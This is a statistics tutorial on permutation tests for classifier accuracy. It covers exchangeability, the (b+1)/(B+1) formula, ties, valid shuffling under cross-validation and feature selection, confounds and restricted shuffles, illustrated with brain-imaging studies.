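# Permutation tests for comparing classifiers: false positives, statistical power and the cost of repeated training

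## How a permutation test works

A permutation test is a significance test that compares an observed score with the scores from random rearrangements of the same data. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1930s, largely for experiments such as fertilizer trials. Machine learning researchers now use it to judge classifiers, programs that sort cases into classes such as "patient" and "healthy". The test needs no theoretical formula for how scores vary by chance, because it estimates that variation from the rearranged data.

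A permutation test uses a classifier's real predictions and the real labels to work out what score to expect by chance. Suppose a classifier sorts 100 brain scans into two classes and gets 60 right. Someone who tossed a coin for each scan would expect about 50 right, and would get 60 or more about 2.8% of the time. The score would be fair evidence of learning if coin tosses were the right comparison, but they may not be. If 90 of the scans come from healthy people, a program that always answers "healthy" gets 90 right, so 60 is a poor score. Whether one prediction is correct may also depend on whether others are, as happens when the predictions come from several models trained on overlapping data.

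A trained model is the fixed classifier that results from one training run. A held-out set is a group of labelled cases that researchers use only for scoring. When data are too scarce for a held-out set, researchers often use cross-validation, in which they split the data into parts called folds and score each fold with a model trained on the others. The test statistic is the number they compute from the data, such as accuracy.

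The null hypothesis is the statement of no effect that the researcher hopes to reject, here roughly that the labels are unrelated to the model's predictions. The p-value is the probability of getting a score at least as good as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Before looking at the result, the researcher picks a threshold α, usually 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis if p is at or below α. The false positive rate is how often a test rejects a true null hypothesis, and a valid test keeps this rate at or below α. Power is how often the test rejects the null hypothesis when a given real effect exists.

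### Eight cases by hand

For example, a held-out set might contain four patients and four healthy controls, and a fixed model might label four of the eight people "patient" and four "control". Each shuffle randomly reassigns the eight true labels, one to each person, and leaves the model's predictions unchanged. The model is then scored again using the shuffled labels.

With so few cases, one can list every possible assignment of the labels. There are 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 1,680 ways to pick four people, one at a time, to receive the "patient" cards. Each group of four can be picked in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, so there are 1,680/24 = 70 ways to assign the labels. If the labels are unrelated to the predictions, the true assignment is equally likely to be any of the 70.

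Only one assignment matches the model's predictions for all eight people. For a score of six, three of the "patient" cards must fall among the four people the model classified as patients, which can happen in 4 ways, and the fourth must fall among the other four people, also in 4 ways. That makes 4 × 4 = 16 assignments. Odd scores cannot occur, because for every patient the model misclassifies as a control, it also misclassifies a control as a patient.

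| Cases right | Assignments with this score | Assignments at least this good | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1/70 = 0.014 |
| 6 | 16 | 17 | 17/70 = 0.243 |
| 4 | 36 | 53 | 53/70 = 0.757 |
| 2 | 16 | 69 | 69/70 = 0.986 |
| 0 | 1 | 70 | 70/70 = 1 |

A perfect score therefore rejects the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level. Chance alone would get at least six out of eight right (75% accuracy) about one time in four, so a score of six is not significant.

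The statistician Ronald Fisher used this arithmetic in his 1935 book *The Design of Experiments*, reprinted in part as *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (Fisher, 1956), to test a woman's claim that she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. He described giving her eight cups, four of each kind, in random order. He also explained why the p-value has to include results better than the observed one. If the counts were reversed, with 16 ways to get everything right and only one way to make a single mistake of each kind, the result with mistakes would be rare, but it would be no sign of skill, because guessing would often produce something better.

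Fisher also considered other numbers of cups. With three of each kind there are only 20 assignments, so a perfect score has a probability of 1 in 20, and no result could be significant for an experimenter who requires a lower probability than that. With six of each kind there are 924 assignments. One of these is perfect and 36 have one mistake of each kind, so getting ten out of twelve right gives p = 37/924 = 0.040.

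The same count settles the opening question, at least for one version of it. If 50 of the 100 scans come from patients and the model calls 50 of them "patient", then 60 right gives p = 0.036. There are about 10²⁹ ways to assign those labels, and nobody could list them. For plain accuracy a textbook formula does the counting, but for most other statistics no such formula exists, and researchers draw a random sample of shuffles. Let B be the number of random shuffles and b the number of them that score at least as well as the true labels. The p-value is then

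p = (b + 1)/(B + 1).

### Exchangeability and the proof

The formula requires one condition, exchangeability. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) define random variables Z₁, …, Zₙ as exchangeable if, for every permutation σ of the positions, (Z₁, …, Zₙ) has the same joint distribution as (Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(n)). Informally, the values are equally likely to appear in any order. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, but the test doesn't require independence. In the example with four patients and four controls, the labels are not independent, because any seven of them determine the eighth, but they are still exchangeable if every order is equally likely.

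Fisher's tea experiment also shows what happens when the condition fails. Suppose someone puts sugar in all the milk-first cups and in none of the others. A taster who cannot detect the order of pouring will still sort the cups by sweetness, and will get either all eight right or all eight wrong. Her chance of a perfect score rises from 1 in 70 to 1 in 2. The same problem arises if a classifier's eight test cases are really four scans of one person and four of another. Each person's scans share a label, so a model that can only tell the two people apart has an even chance of a perfect score.

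In the proof, which assumes exchangeability, T₀ is the score with the true labels and T₁, …, T_B are the scores after the B shuffles.

1. Under the null hypothesis, the true labelling is like one more random shuffle. Given the pile of label cards, every order was equally likely to be the true one. The B + 1 scores T₀, T₁, …, T_B are therefore exchangeable too.
2. Sort these scores from best to worst, and suppose for now that no two are equal. Then T₀ is equally likely to hold any of the B + 1 places, each with probability 1/(B + 1).
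3. The place of T₀ is b + 1, because b shuffled scores lie ahead of it. The p-value is thus its place divided by the number of places.
4. So p is at or below α only if T₀ holds one of the first α(B + 1) places, rounded down to a whole number. The probability of that is at most α(B + 1)/(B + 1) = α.

With 99 shuffles and α = 0.05, the test rejects the null hypothesis when the true labels' score is among the top five of the 100 scores, and the false positive rate is exactly 5%. With 50 shuffles, it rejects when that score is in the top two of 51, and the rate is 3.9%. The test is still valid with few shuffles, although using few has other drawbacks.

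*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) notes that permutation tests are valid without any assumptions about the statistic. This is a large part of their appeal for machine learning. The statistic can be accuracy on a held-out set or the result of an elaborate cross-validation whose theoretical distribution is unknown, as long as the researcher fixes it in advance and computes it the same way for every shuffle.

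The first step relies on an implicit requirement about which shuffles are allowed. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, observed that earlier arguments had treated shuffled data as independent draws from the null distribution. They are not independent, because every shuffle reuses the observed data. The proof works if the set of allowed rearrangements is a group, meaning that it includes leaving the data unchanged, it contains the reverse of every rearrangement in it, and doing any two in a row gives a rearrangement that is also in the set. The set of all possible rearrangements is a group, but a hand-picked selection may not be.

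Ramdas, Barber and colleagues (2022), in *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions*, give a small example of a permutation test with too many false positives. The data are four independent random numbers from the same normal distribution, and the statistic is the sum of the first two. The test uses three arrangements: the original order, one that swaps the first number with the third and the second with the fourth, and one that swaps the first with the fourth and the second with the third. Both swaps move the last two numbers to the front, so they give the same sum. The original sum is larger than this half the time, and p is then 1/3. A test at α = 1/3 therefore has a false positive rate of 1/2.

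Selecting permutations in this way is risky in practice because it can seem sensible. Some researchers have used only "balanced" permutations, which move exactly half of each group into the other. Ramdas and colleagues cite work showing that these can produce far too many false positives at low values of α, and they give a correction that makes any selection valid. For someone testing a classifier, it is simpler to draw permutations uniformly from all possible ones and keep any that happen to resemble the true labelling.

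### Why the formula adds one

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, showed why a test is invalid if it computes the p-value as b/B, the fraction of shuffles that do at least as well. Many programs have used this formula. The test is invalid even though b/B is an unbiased estimate of the p-value from all possible shuffles and converges to that value as B grows.

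Under the null hypothesis and without ties, b is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to B. That is B + 1 possibilities, not B. The fraction b/B is at or below α when b is 0, 1, 2 and so on up to αB, rounded down. Counting the zero, the false positive rate is

(⌊αB⌋ + 1)/(B + 1),

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. For α = 0.05 and 20 shuffles this is 2/21, or 9.5%, nearly double the stated rate. For 100 shuffles it is 5.9%, and for 1,000 it is 5.1%.

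The excess is small at the end of that list, but it grows relative to α as α shrinks. With 100 shuffles and α = 0.001, the plain fraction falls below the threshold whenever b is zero, which happens once in 101 times, about ten times the intended rate. Phipson and Smyth were writing for geneticists, who may run one test for each of 30,000 genes. With 1,000 shuffles per gene, about 30 genes will get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene has any effect, and no correction for multiple testing can remove these zeros. A researcher who fits a separate classifier to each of several thousand brain regions runs the same risk.

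The remedy is to count the true labelling as one of the arrangements. This adds one to the denominator, which counts all the arrangements, and one to the numerator, which counts those that do at least as well as the true labelling. The 70 arrangements in the eight-case example already included the true labelling, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/70.

When shuffles can repeat, a random shuffle sometimes reproduces the true labelling and raises b, so the formula gives a slightly larger p-value than necessary. Phipson and Smyth considered two groups of five, which have 252 possible assignments. If none of 100 random shuffles matches the observed score, the formula gives 0.0099, while the exact value is 0.0080. The error is conservative and shrinks as the number of possible assignments grows. With a hundred scans, it is far too small to matter.

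### Ties

The proof assumed that no two scores were equal. Accuracy scores are often equal, because accuracy is a count of correct answers and can take only a few values. In the eight-case example, the 70 assignments produce only five different scores.

The guarantee still holds when there are ties. If ties were broken at random, the true labelling would again be equally likely to take any rank, and the proof would still work. The formula instead includes in b every shuffle that does at least as well as the true labelling, which ranks the true labelling last among those it ties with. Compared with random tie-breaking, this can only raise the p-value and lower the false positive rate. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) states the general result that, with ties, the distribution of the rank dominates the uniform distribution.

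Ties make the test less sensitive. *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2019) lists the false positive rates that the eight-cup experiment can attain: 1/70, 17/70, 53/70 and 69/70. A researcher who sets the level at 5% gets a rate of 1/70, or 1.4%, because only a perfect score is significant at that level. Statisticians call such a test conservative. The effect is smaller with larger test sets. In the version of the opening example with 50 scans in each class, 60 correct gives p = 0.036 and 58 correct gives p = 0.081, so a test at the 5% level has a false positive rate of 3.6%.

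The p-value has to count shuffles that tie with the observed score as well as those that beat it. With eight cases, only one assignment beats a score of six. Counting just that one and the observed assignment would give a p-value of 2/70 = 0.029, so the test would reject for six right as well as for eight. Its false positive rate would be 17/70, almost one in four.

A legitimate fix goes back to the statistician Wassily Hoeffding in 1952. The researcher always rejects above the borderline score, and at the borderline rejects with a probability that brings the total false positive rate to exactly α. For eight cases at the 5% level, the researcher always rejects for eight right and rejects for six right with probability 2.5/16, or about 0.16. The 2014 paper by Hemerik and Goeman extends the method to random shuffles. The drawback of the method is that two people with the same data and the same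 model can reach opposite conclusions. Most researchers will probably prefer a slightly conservative test, or a statistic with finer steps than accuracy.

### From tea cups to brain scans

*What is a randomization test?* (2022) credits the permutation test to Fisher's 1935 book and names E. J. G. Pitman, in 1937, among those who immediately extended the idea. It also notes that the methodologist Patrick Onghena thinks Fisher should not get the credit. Most early authors went through every allowed rearrangement of the data. Phipson and Smyth trace the use of a random subset of permutations to Meyer Dwass in 1957, but Hemerik (2023), in *On the term "randomization test"*, notes that Eden and Yates had already shuffled at random in 1933. The earliest use of the name "permutation test" that Hemerik found dates from 1952.

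One of these disputes over words matters for classifiers. Some statisticians reserve the name "randomization test" for experiments like the tea experiment, in which Fisher put the cups in random order himself. That random ordering guaranteed the 1-in-70 figure whatever else differed between the cups. Researchers who test a classifier on patients can't assign Alzheimer's disease at random, so their test is closer to a thought experiment that Fisher published in 1936, in which he compared the heights of 100 Englishmen and 100 Frenchmen by shuffling all 200 measurements. In both cases, the guarantee depends on an assumption about how the people entered the sample.

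*Permutation Tests for Classification* (Golland and Fischl, 2003) gives an early and clear account of the method for classifiers. Golland and Fischl were working with brain scans that had very many measurements and few subjects. With such data, a flexible classifier can easily find a pattern that matches the labels by chance, and the usual theoretical bounds on error are too loose to help. They proposed shuffling the labels many times, repeating the whole process of training and testing each time, and counting how often the shuffled data gave an error as low as the real data did.

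Their main example used the thickness of the cortex in 50 people with dementia of the Alzheimer type and 50 healthy people of matched age. Linear support vector machine classifiers trained on 40 scans at a time reached about 70% accuracy on other scans. Using more test scans in each round barely changed the accuracy, but it lowered the p-value from 0.17 with 10 test scans to 0.05 with 20 and 0.007 with 40. The same accuracy is therefore stronger evidence when it is measured on more test scans. In a second example, they used one person's brain activity to tell whether the person was looking at faces or houses. These classes were much easier to separate, and six test scans per round were enough to give p < 0.05, with 93% accuracy.

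Their procedure left out the +1, but with 10,000 shuffles this changes a p-value by at most 0.0001, so their results still hold. Each shuffle involved 1,000 rounds of cross-validation, so each combination of training and test size required ten million training runs, which was feasible for small linear classifiers.

Golland and Fischl described the null hypothesis in two ways. In their general introduction to testing, it is that the two classes have identical data distributions. When they discuss classifiers, it is that the chosen type of classifier cannot reliably learn the relationship between data and labels. These claims differ because two classes can differ in ways that a linear classifier cannot detect. Shuffling the labels fits the first claim better.

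## What shuffling the labels tests, and when its false positive rate holds

Golland and Fischl's first description of the null hypothesis, that the two classes have identical data distributions, is close to an exact statement of what label shuffling tests. Write X for the features of a case, meaning the measurements the classifier uses, and Y for its label. The null hypothesis is that features and labels are independent:

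P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y).

The null hypothesis is that the features follow the same distribution in every class. If that is true and the cases are independent draws, the labels are exchangeable given the features, and the false positive rate stays at or below α. A small p-value may therefore mean that the features are related to the labels, that the cases were not exchangeable, or that the result is one of the false positives a valid test still produces at a rate of up to α. Shuffling only the labels of a held-out set, without retraining the model, tests the narrower hypothesis that the labels are independent of that model's predictions.

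Shuffling the labels tests whether they are independent of the predictions, which is different from testing whether accuracy equals 50%. Take 100 brain scans again, 90 from healthy people and 10 from patients, and suppose a model classifies 50 of them as "patient", including all ten real patients. It gets 60 right, while always predicting "healthy" would get 90 right. If the labels were unrelated to the predictions, about five patients on average would be among those 50 people, and the probability that all ten would be is 0.0006. The test correctly rejects independence, because the predictions do contain information about who is ill.

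A significant result does not show that a model is useful either. With 100,000 held-out cases split evenly between two classes, a model that answers "patient" half the time and gets 50.3% right has p = 0.03, because a test set that large makes even tiny departures from chance detectable. *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding* (2026) has a less extreme example, in which a model sorts brain recordings of silent speech into ten classes. The researchers kept its predictions for 1,000 test recordings fixed and shuffled the test labels 100,000 times. No shuffle reached the real accuracy of 22.6%, so p was 1/100,001. Any accuracy of 12.3% or more would have been significant at the 0.01 level, though a model with 12.3% accuracy gets 877 of the 1,000 recordings wrong.

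The null hypothesis also concerns only the population that supplied the cases. Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, studied five pretrained networks that turn EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity into features. Zare trained classifiers on these features to tell which of two data sets a recording came from. The AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random case from one class above a random case from the other, was 1.000 for all five networks. With shuffled labels it averaged between 0.488 and 0.506, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. If all the dementia patients in a study came from one of those data sets and all the controls from the other, a classifier could diagnose everyone correctly from whatever distinguishes the data sets, pass the permutation test, and still fail on patients from another hospital.

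### Confounds and repeated subjects

A confound is a third factor related to both the features and the labels. *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (Mozaffari and Nadi, 2026) reports one in a public data set of programmers' eye movements. Each programmer read two short programs and answered comprehension questions. A classifier that used only the extent and shape of the area a programmer looked at separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.72. However, one program accounted for most of the wrong answers, and its code is laid out differently from the other's. When Mozaffari and Nadi shuffled the answers only among readings of the same program, the classifier's AUC still averaged 0.71.

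An unrestricted shuffle would have broken the link between program and answer, and the shuffled AUC would have been near 0.5. Rejecting the null hypothesis would then have been correct, but only because gaze and answers in these data are related through the layout of the code. Mozaffari and Nadi found no detectable signal among readings of the same program.

Repeated subjects cause a different problem, the loss of exchangeability described earlier. Suppose a held-out set has ten people, five of them patients, with 20 scans each. A model recognises individuals well enough to give all of a person's scans the same label. It calls five people "patient" and gets eight of the ten people right, so 160 of the 200 scans are correct. If the researcher shuffles the 200 scan labels freely, the probability of a score at least that good is about 3 in 10¹⁸. If the researcher shuffles the diagnoses among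 the ten people, so that each person's scans still share a label, the probability is 26/252, or about 0.10. Only the second calculation is valid, because the sample contains only ten independent diagnoses.

Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, measured the size of the error by simulation. Each simulated participant contributed between 8 and 30 stretches of sensor data, called windows, and the data were unrelated to the participants' labels. One procedure treated every window as an independent case and applied the Mann–Whitney test, which is itself a permutation test based on ranks. At a nominal 5% level, it rejected the null hypothesis in 70% of simulated studies with 20 participants, 77% with 40 and 80% with 80. Adding participants does not help, because the procedure still treats each participant's windows as independent. The average AUC was between 0.48 and 0.53,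 which is close to chance, so the problem did not show up in the scores.

Alve's recommended test shuffles the labels between participants, keeping all of a participant's windows under the same label, and repeats the analysis. Its false positive rates were 10%, 3.3% and 2.5% for the three sample sizes. Each rate comes from only 40 to 60 simulated studies, so although 10% looks too high, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 3% to 24%.

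### Shuffling features instead of labels

After a test rejects independence, a researcher may want to know what kind of relationship the classifier found. Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, compared two tests for this purpose. Test 1 is the ordinary test, which shuffles the labels. Test 2 keeps the labels fixed and shuffles each feature independently within each class. For example, it shuffles the first feature's values among the patients, then the second feature's values, and so on, and does the same among the controls. The researcher then trains and scores the classifier on the shuffled data.

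This leaves every feature's distribution within each class exactly as it was, and removes only the connections between features. The null hypothesis of Test 2 is therefore that the features are independent of each other within each class:

P(X₁, …, X_m | Y) = P(X₁ | Y) × … × P(X_m | Y).

If the classifier does significantly better on the real data than on the rearranged data, it is using combinations of features and not just adding up the evidence from each feature separately.

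The standard illustration is XOR ("exclusive or"). Suppose there are two yes-or-no features, all four combinations are equally common, and a person is a patient if exactly one feature is "yes". Each feature is useless alone, because half the patients and half the controls have a "yes" on it. Together the two features determine the label, so a decision tree that splits on both can classify every case correctly. Test 1 rejects because shuffling the labels lowers accuracy to about 50%. Test 2 also rejects, because moving the features separately within each class makes all four combinations about equally common among both patients and controls, which leaves the tree nothing to learn.

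Now suppose that each feature alone predicts the correct class 80% of the time, and that their errors are independent. A classifier with both features gets about 80% right. Shuffling the labels lowers this to 50%, but shuffling the features within classes leaves it about the same, because the features were already independent within each class. Test 1 therefore rejects, and Test 2 usually does not.

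| Data | Real accuracy | After shuffling labels | After shuffling features within classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 100% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Two independent clues | about 80% | about 50% | about 80% |
| Three copies of one clue, majority vote | about 80% | about 50% | about 90% |

Test 2 detects only dependence that helps the classifier, so failing to reject is not evidence that the features are independent. In the last row, the three features are identical copies of one clue. They are always right or wrong together, so a majority vote among them is right 80% of the time, the same as a single copy. Shuffling makes their errors independent, which raises the vote's accuracy to 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896. The real score is then worse than the shuffled ones, and the test does not reject.

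XOR also shows how accuracy can be 50% when independence is false. Logistic regression adds up a weighted contribution from each feature, but neither XOR feature predicts the label on its own, so the model does no better than chance. Test 1 will rarely reject with such a model, even though the two features together determine the label completely.

Ojala and Garriga evaluated both tests on synthetic and real data. They concluded that Test 2 clearly shows whether a classifier uses dependence between features, and suggested that it could help researchers find descriptive features that improve a classifier. Test 2 does not replace Test 1, because a classifier can learn a great deal from features that are independent within classes.

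### Four ways to shuffle in cross-validation

With one training set and a separate test set, there are several valid ways to shuffle the labels, and *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) distinguishes two. The first keeps the trained classifier and shuffles only the test labels, which tests whether that classifier's accuracy differs from chance. The second shuffles all the labels, then retrains and rescores, which tests whether the training method can learn any classifier whose accuracy differs from chance.

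A researcher can also shuffle only the training labels, retrain, and score each new classifier on the unchanged test set. Kong and Li (2026) did this in *Same Evidence, Different Target* with simple classifiers trained on the internal states of language models. They shuffled the labels of the 144 training examples 1,000 times, retrained the classifier each time, and scored it on the same 98 test prompts. The permutations that shuffle labels only within the training set, or only within the test set, still form a group, so the usual proof applies.

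Cross-validation removes this freedom, because every case serves for testing in one fold and for training in the others. The literature contains four main ways to shuffle:

1. Shuffle all the labels once, then repeat the entire cross-validation, using the shuffled labels for both training and scoring.
2. Shuffle only the training labels, train a model in each fold, and score its predictions against the true labels.
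3. Draw a new shuffle for each fold, so that the same person may be a "patient" in one fold and a "control" in the next.
4. Run the cross-validation once with the true labels, keep its predictions, and shuffle only the labels used to score them.

A small example shows what goes wrong with the last three. Four patients and four controls have scans that happen to form four look-alike pairs. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new person the label of the most similar person in the training set. Cross-validation leaves out one person at a time, so each person receives their look-alike's label. Both predictions for a pair are therefore right if its labels match and wrong otherwise.

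Under the null hypothesis, all 70 ways to assign the labels are equally likely. In 6 of them every pair matches and the score is perfect. The score is four out of eight in 48 others and zero in the remaining 16. The correct p-value for a perfect score is therefore 6/70 = 0.086, and shuffling all the labels and rerunning the cross-validation gives this value.

Shuffling only the training labels does not, so a shuffled run is perfect only if the shuffled label of each person's look-alike matches that person's true label for all eight people. This happens in one of 70 assignments, so p = 0.014. Keeping the predictions fixed and shuffling the labels also gives 1/70. Reshuffling in each fold makes the eight predictions independent. Each is right with probability 3/7, because three of the other seven people share the left-out person's label, so p = (3/7)⁸ = 0.001.

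At the 5% level, all three shortcuts reject the null hypothesis whenever the score is perfect, which happens in 8.6% of data sets with no effect. Shuffling separately in each fold has the same 8.6% false positive rate even at the 1% level. With the true labels, if two look-alikes have the same label by chance, the match counts twice, once when each is left out. The shortcuts don't preserve this double counting, so their shuffled scores vary less than real scores do by chance.

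Valente and colleagues (2021) reached the same conclusion with simulations in *Cross-validation and permutations in MVPA* (multi-voxel pattern analysis, which trains classifiers on patterns of brain activity). They compared the false positive rates of different shuffling strategies and found that the only valid one was to estimate the entire cross-validation error again for each shuffled data set. They also compared the power of different cross-validation schemes, using simulations and brain scans from the Human Connectome Project. The most powerful was repeated split-half cross-validation, which trains on half the data and tests on the other half over many different splits. Its accuracy was slightly lower than that of the other schemes, so the most accurate scheme is not necessarily the best at detecting an effect.

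Researchers had been less sure a few years earlier. Etzel and Braver (2013), in *MVPA permutation schemes*, pointed out that "we did a permutation test" could refer to several procedures with different results. They distinguished dataset-wise shuffling, which relabels the cases before cross-validation begins, from fold-wise shuffling, which relabels them separately for each fold. Their example was one person who did two tasks during three runs in a scanner, with three blocks of each task per run. Cross-validation left out one run at a time. In Etzel's blog post about the paper, two simulated data sets gave these p-values, shown here beside those for the eight people:

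| What is shuffled | Eight people, perfect score | Etzel's first data set | Etzel's second data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels, once (dataset-wise) | 0.086 | 0.013 | 0.061 |
| Training labels only, once | 0.014 | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| All labels, anew in each fold (fold-wise) | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| Training labels only, anew in each fold | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Scoring labels only, predictions kept | 0.014 | – | – |

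The full dataset-wise shuffle gives the largest p-value in every column, and for Etzel's second data set it is the only one above 0.05. Etzel favoured it as the most rigorous for data like these because it preserves more of the structure of the real analysis, but offered no universal rule. Two data sets are too few to settle the question, and Valente and colleagues' simulations and the small example above are better reasons to rerun the whole analysis.

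Much recent work repeats the training after each shuffle. In *Covariance-based analysis of spindle-band EEG during declarative and non-declarative odor cueing*, Lai, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to tell from sleepers' EEG whether they were smelling an odour linked to an earlier memory task. For each participant and condition, they shuffled the labels 1,000 times and ran five rounds of five-fold cross-validation on each shuffle, a total of 25,000 training runs. *Interpretable machine learning predicts Parkinson's disease severity using motion-corrected QSM MRI* (2026) did the same for a numerical outcome, rerunning the whole analysis, including tuning, for each of 200 shuffles. With that many shuffles, the smallest possible p-value was 1/201.

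Some software and tutorials still use these shortcuts. The instructions for *MVPANI*, a 2020 toolkit for analysing brain images, describe shuffling only the training labels and calculating the p-value as the fraction of shuffled scores at least as good as the real one, without adding one to the numerator and denominator. Shuffling only the training labels is harmless with a separate test set but not with cross-validation, while the p-value formula is wrong with either.

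Some studies have naturally separate training and test data. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-format attentional template during preparation in human visual cortex*, trained classifiers on brain activity recorded while people looked at tilted lines, and tested them on activity recorded while people were only preparing to look for such lines. In the standard version of the task, this transfer was not significant in any of four brain regions (p > 0.13), although classifiers trained and tested on the preparation period beat chance. Etzel suggested that for transfer between independent data sets, it may be preferable to shuffle the labels of only one.

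### Feature selection, tuning and folds

"Rerun everything" includes every step that uses the labels, even steps that come before cross-validation. Feature selection is the most dangerous step to leave out. Suppose a study has 20 patients, 20 controls and 1,000 features that are random coin flips. Each feature matches at least 30 of the 40 labels with probability 0.0011, so there is a two-in-three chance that at least one feature does. The researcher picks the best-matching feature using all 40 people, then cross-validates a classifier that uses only that feature. The classifier will typically get about 75% right, because the selection step has already used the labels of every test case.

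If the researcher shuffles the labels but keeps the selected feature, the shuffled accuracies centre on roughly 50%, so the result looks highly significant and the false positive rate is close to 100%. If the researcher instead repeats the selection for each shuffle, every shuffled data set gets whichever of the thousand features best matches its shuffled labels, and an accuracy of 75% is not unusual.

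Repeating the selection makes the p-value valid, but the accuracy estimate of 75% is still too high, because the classifier would get 50% right on new people. To fix the estimate, the researcher must select features within each training set only. *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (2016) makes the general point that a biased accuracy estimate can still be used for testing as long as the false positive rate holds. It therefore considers even resubstitution accuracy, measured on the cases the model was trained on, as a test statistic.

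Choosing between models has the same effect as choosing between features, on a smaller scale. Alve simulated studies of 40 participants, with no real effect, in which the analyst tried several models and reported a score based on the winners. One version of the test refitted only the winning model after each shuffle, and the other repeated the entire model selection.

| Candidate models | False positives, winner only | False positives, whole competition |
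|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 4 | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| 8 | 24.0% | 4.0% |

Each row rests on only 25 to 30 simulated studies, so the 24% is about six false positives. The direction is still as expected, and Alve's null distributions explain it. With eight candidates, the top 5% of shuffled scores began at an AUC of 0.667 for the winner alone and at 0.719 with the competition repeated. A researcher using the first distribution would therefore set the AUC threshold for significance about 0.05 too low. Alve's simulation ran the competition inside each training set, which is good practice for estimating accuracy, but the competition still had to be repeated after each shuffle.

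The folds can depend on the labels. Many researchers use stratified folds, which contain the same proportion of each class. If they build these folds from the true labels and reuse them for the shuffles, only the true labels are perfectly balanced across them. The imbalance usually lowers the shuffled score, because a test fold with too many patients leaves too few in the training set, and the model then leans towards "control". When Alve kept the original folds in an analysis of real wrist-movement recordings, the shuffled AUC averaged 0.471. Rebuilding the folds for each shuffle raised the average to between 0.49 and 0.50.

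*Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* describes rebuilding the folds as standard practice in brain imaging, for this reason. Shuffling the rows of features instead of the labels also works, because each fold then keeps its original labels. Lai and colleagues built stratified folds once per participant and reused them for all 1,000 shuffles, to make the comparison fair. This probably made their shuffled accuracies slightly too low. The error would also affect their group analysis, which compared each participant's real accuracy with the average shuffled one, though none of their effects was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Reusing folds is fine if the researcher drew them without regard to the labels.

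Scores under shuffled labels can average below chance even when the test is valid. Among the eight people in look-alike pairs, the average score over all 70 assignments is 3.4 out of 8, or 43%, because leaving out a person always leaves more people of the other class to train on. The p-value is still exact because the same bias affects the true labels and the shuffled ones. *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* (2026) shuffled labels within participants and found averages just below chance, such as 0.3317 where chance was 0.3333. It judged the resulting p-values to be too small and used other tests for significance. That judgement is right only if the bias did not affect the true labels, for example because their folds were balanced.

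A permutation test can't account for decisions made outside the shuffling procedure. If an analyst tries a dozen analyses on the same data over several months and then runs a permutation test on the best one, the test doesn't account for the others. Alve's remedies are to register the analysis in advance or test it on a new group of people.

### Restricted shuffles

When the cases have structure, the researcher should use only shuffles that would leave the joint distribution unchanged if the null hypothesis were true. Two rules cover most situations. If all the cases in a group share a label, as when each person has one diagnosis and many scans, the label should move with the whole group. If labels vary within a group, as when each person does two tasks, the labels should be shuffled only within each group. Alve's test follows the first rule, and the shuffles within participants in *Cross-subject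 decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* follow the second. Kong and Li's training prompts came in 18 groups, each based on one scenario, so they drew one rearrangement of the labels per group and applied it to all of that group's prompts.

Shuffling within groups also changes the null hypothesis. With G for the group, it becomes

P(X, Y | G) = P(X | G) × P(Y | G),

which allows features and labels to be related through G. This is the hypothesis Mozaffari and Nadi needed for their two programs. An AUC of 0.72 is remarkable beside a null distribution centred on 0.5, and unremarkable beside one centred on 0.71.

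Shuffling can also need restriction when there are no human subjects. *Discriminative calibration* (2023) trained a classifier on batches of simulated examples to check the output of statistical software. Examples in the same batch shared simulated data, so they were not independent. Under the null hypothesis, p-values should be uniformly distributed, but shuffling labels across all the batches produced p-values that were not. Shuffling within each batch solved the problem, and the paper proves that this method is valid.

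Time order is harder to handle. Brain activity measured at one moment resembles activity measured a few seconds later, and scanners drift. Suppose a person does task A for the first half of a run and task B for the second half. A classifier can separate the halves by the drift alone, but a random shuffle scatters the labels across the run, so drift no longer helps to predict them. The classifier will then be more accurate with the true labels than with nearly all the shuffles, even if the tasks have no effect on the brain. Strict alternation probably makes the test conservative instead. Lai and colleagues' sleepers received odour and plain air in turn, so drift could not separate the two conditions, but it could sometimes separate randomly shuffled labels.

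Hebart gives rules for such data in *Statistics for MVPA*, lecture slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health. Researchers should never move labels from one scanner run to another, because scans from the same run resemble each other. They may shuffle labels freely within a run only if successive scans are unrelated. Otherwise they may only swap the two labels throughout a run, so every A becomes a B and every B becomes an A. This keeps the blocks in the same order, so drift can help a classifier as much after the swap as before.

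This caution can leave very few shuffles. With k runs, each with its labels either swapped or not, there are 2ᵏ arrangements. Swapping the labels in every run only renames the classes, which does not change the accuracy of most classifiers, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/2ᵏ. This is 0.008 with eight runs, 0.031 with six and 0.063 with five, so with five runs even a perfect classifier cannot reach the 5% level. A researcher who expects to need restricted shuffles should therefore plan for many short runs, as Valente and colleagues also recommend.

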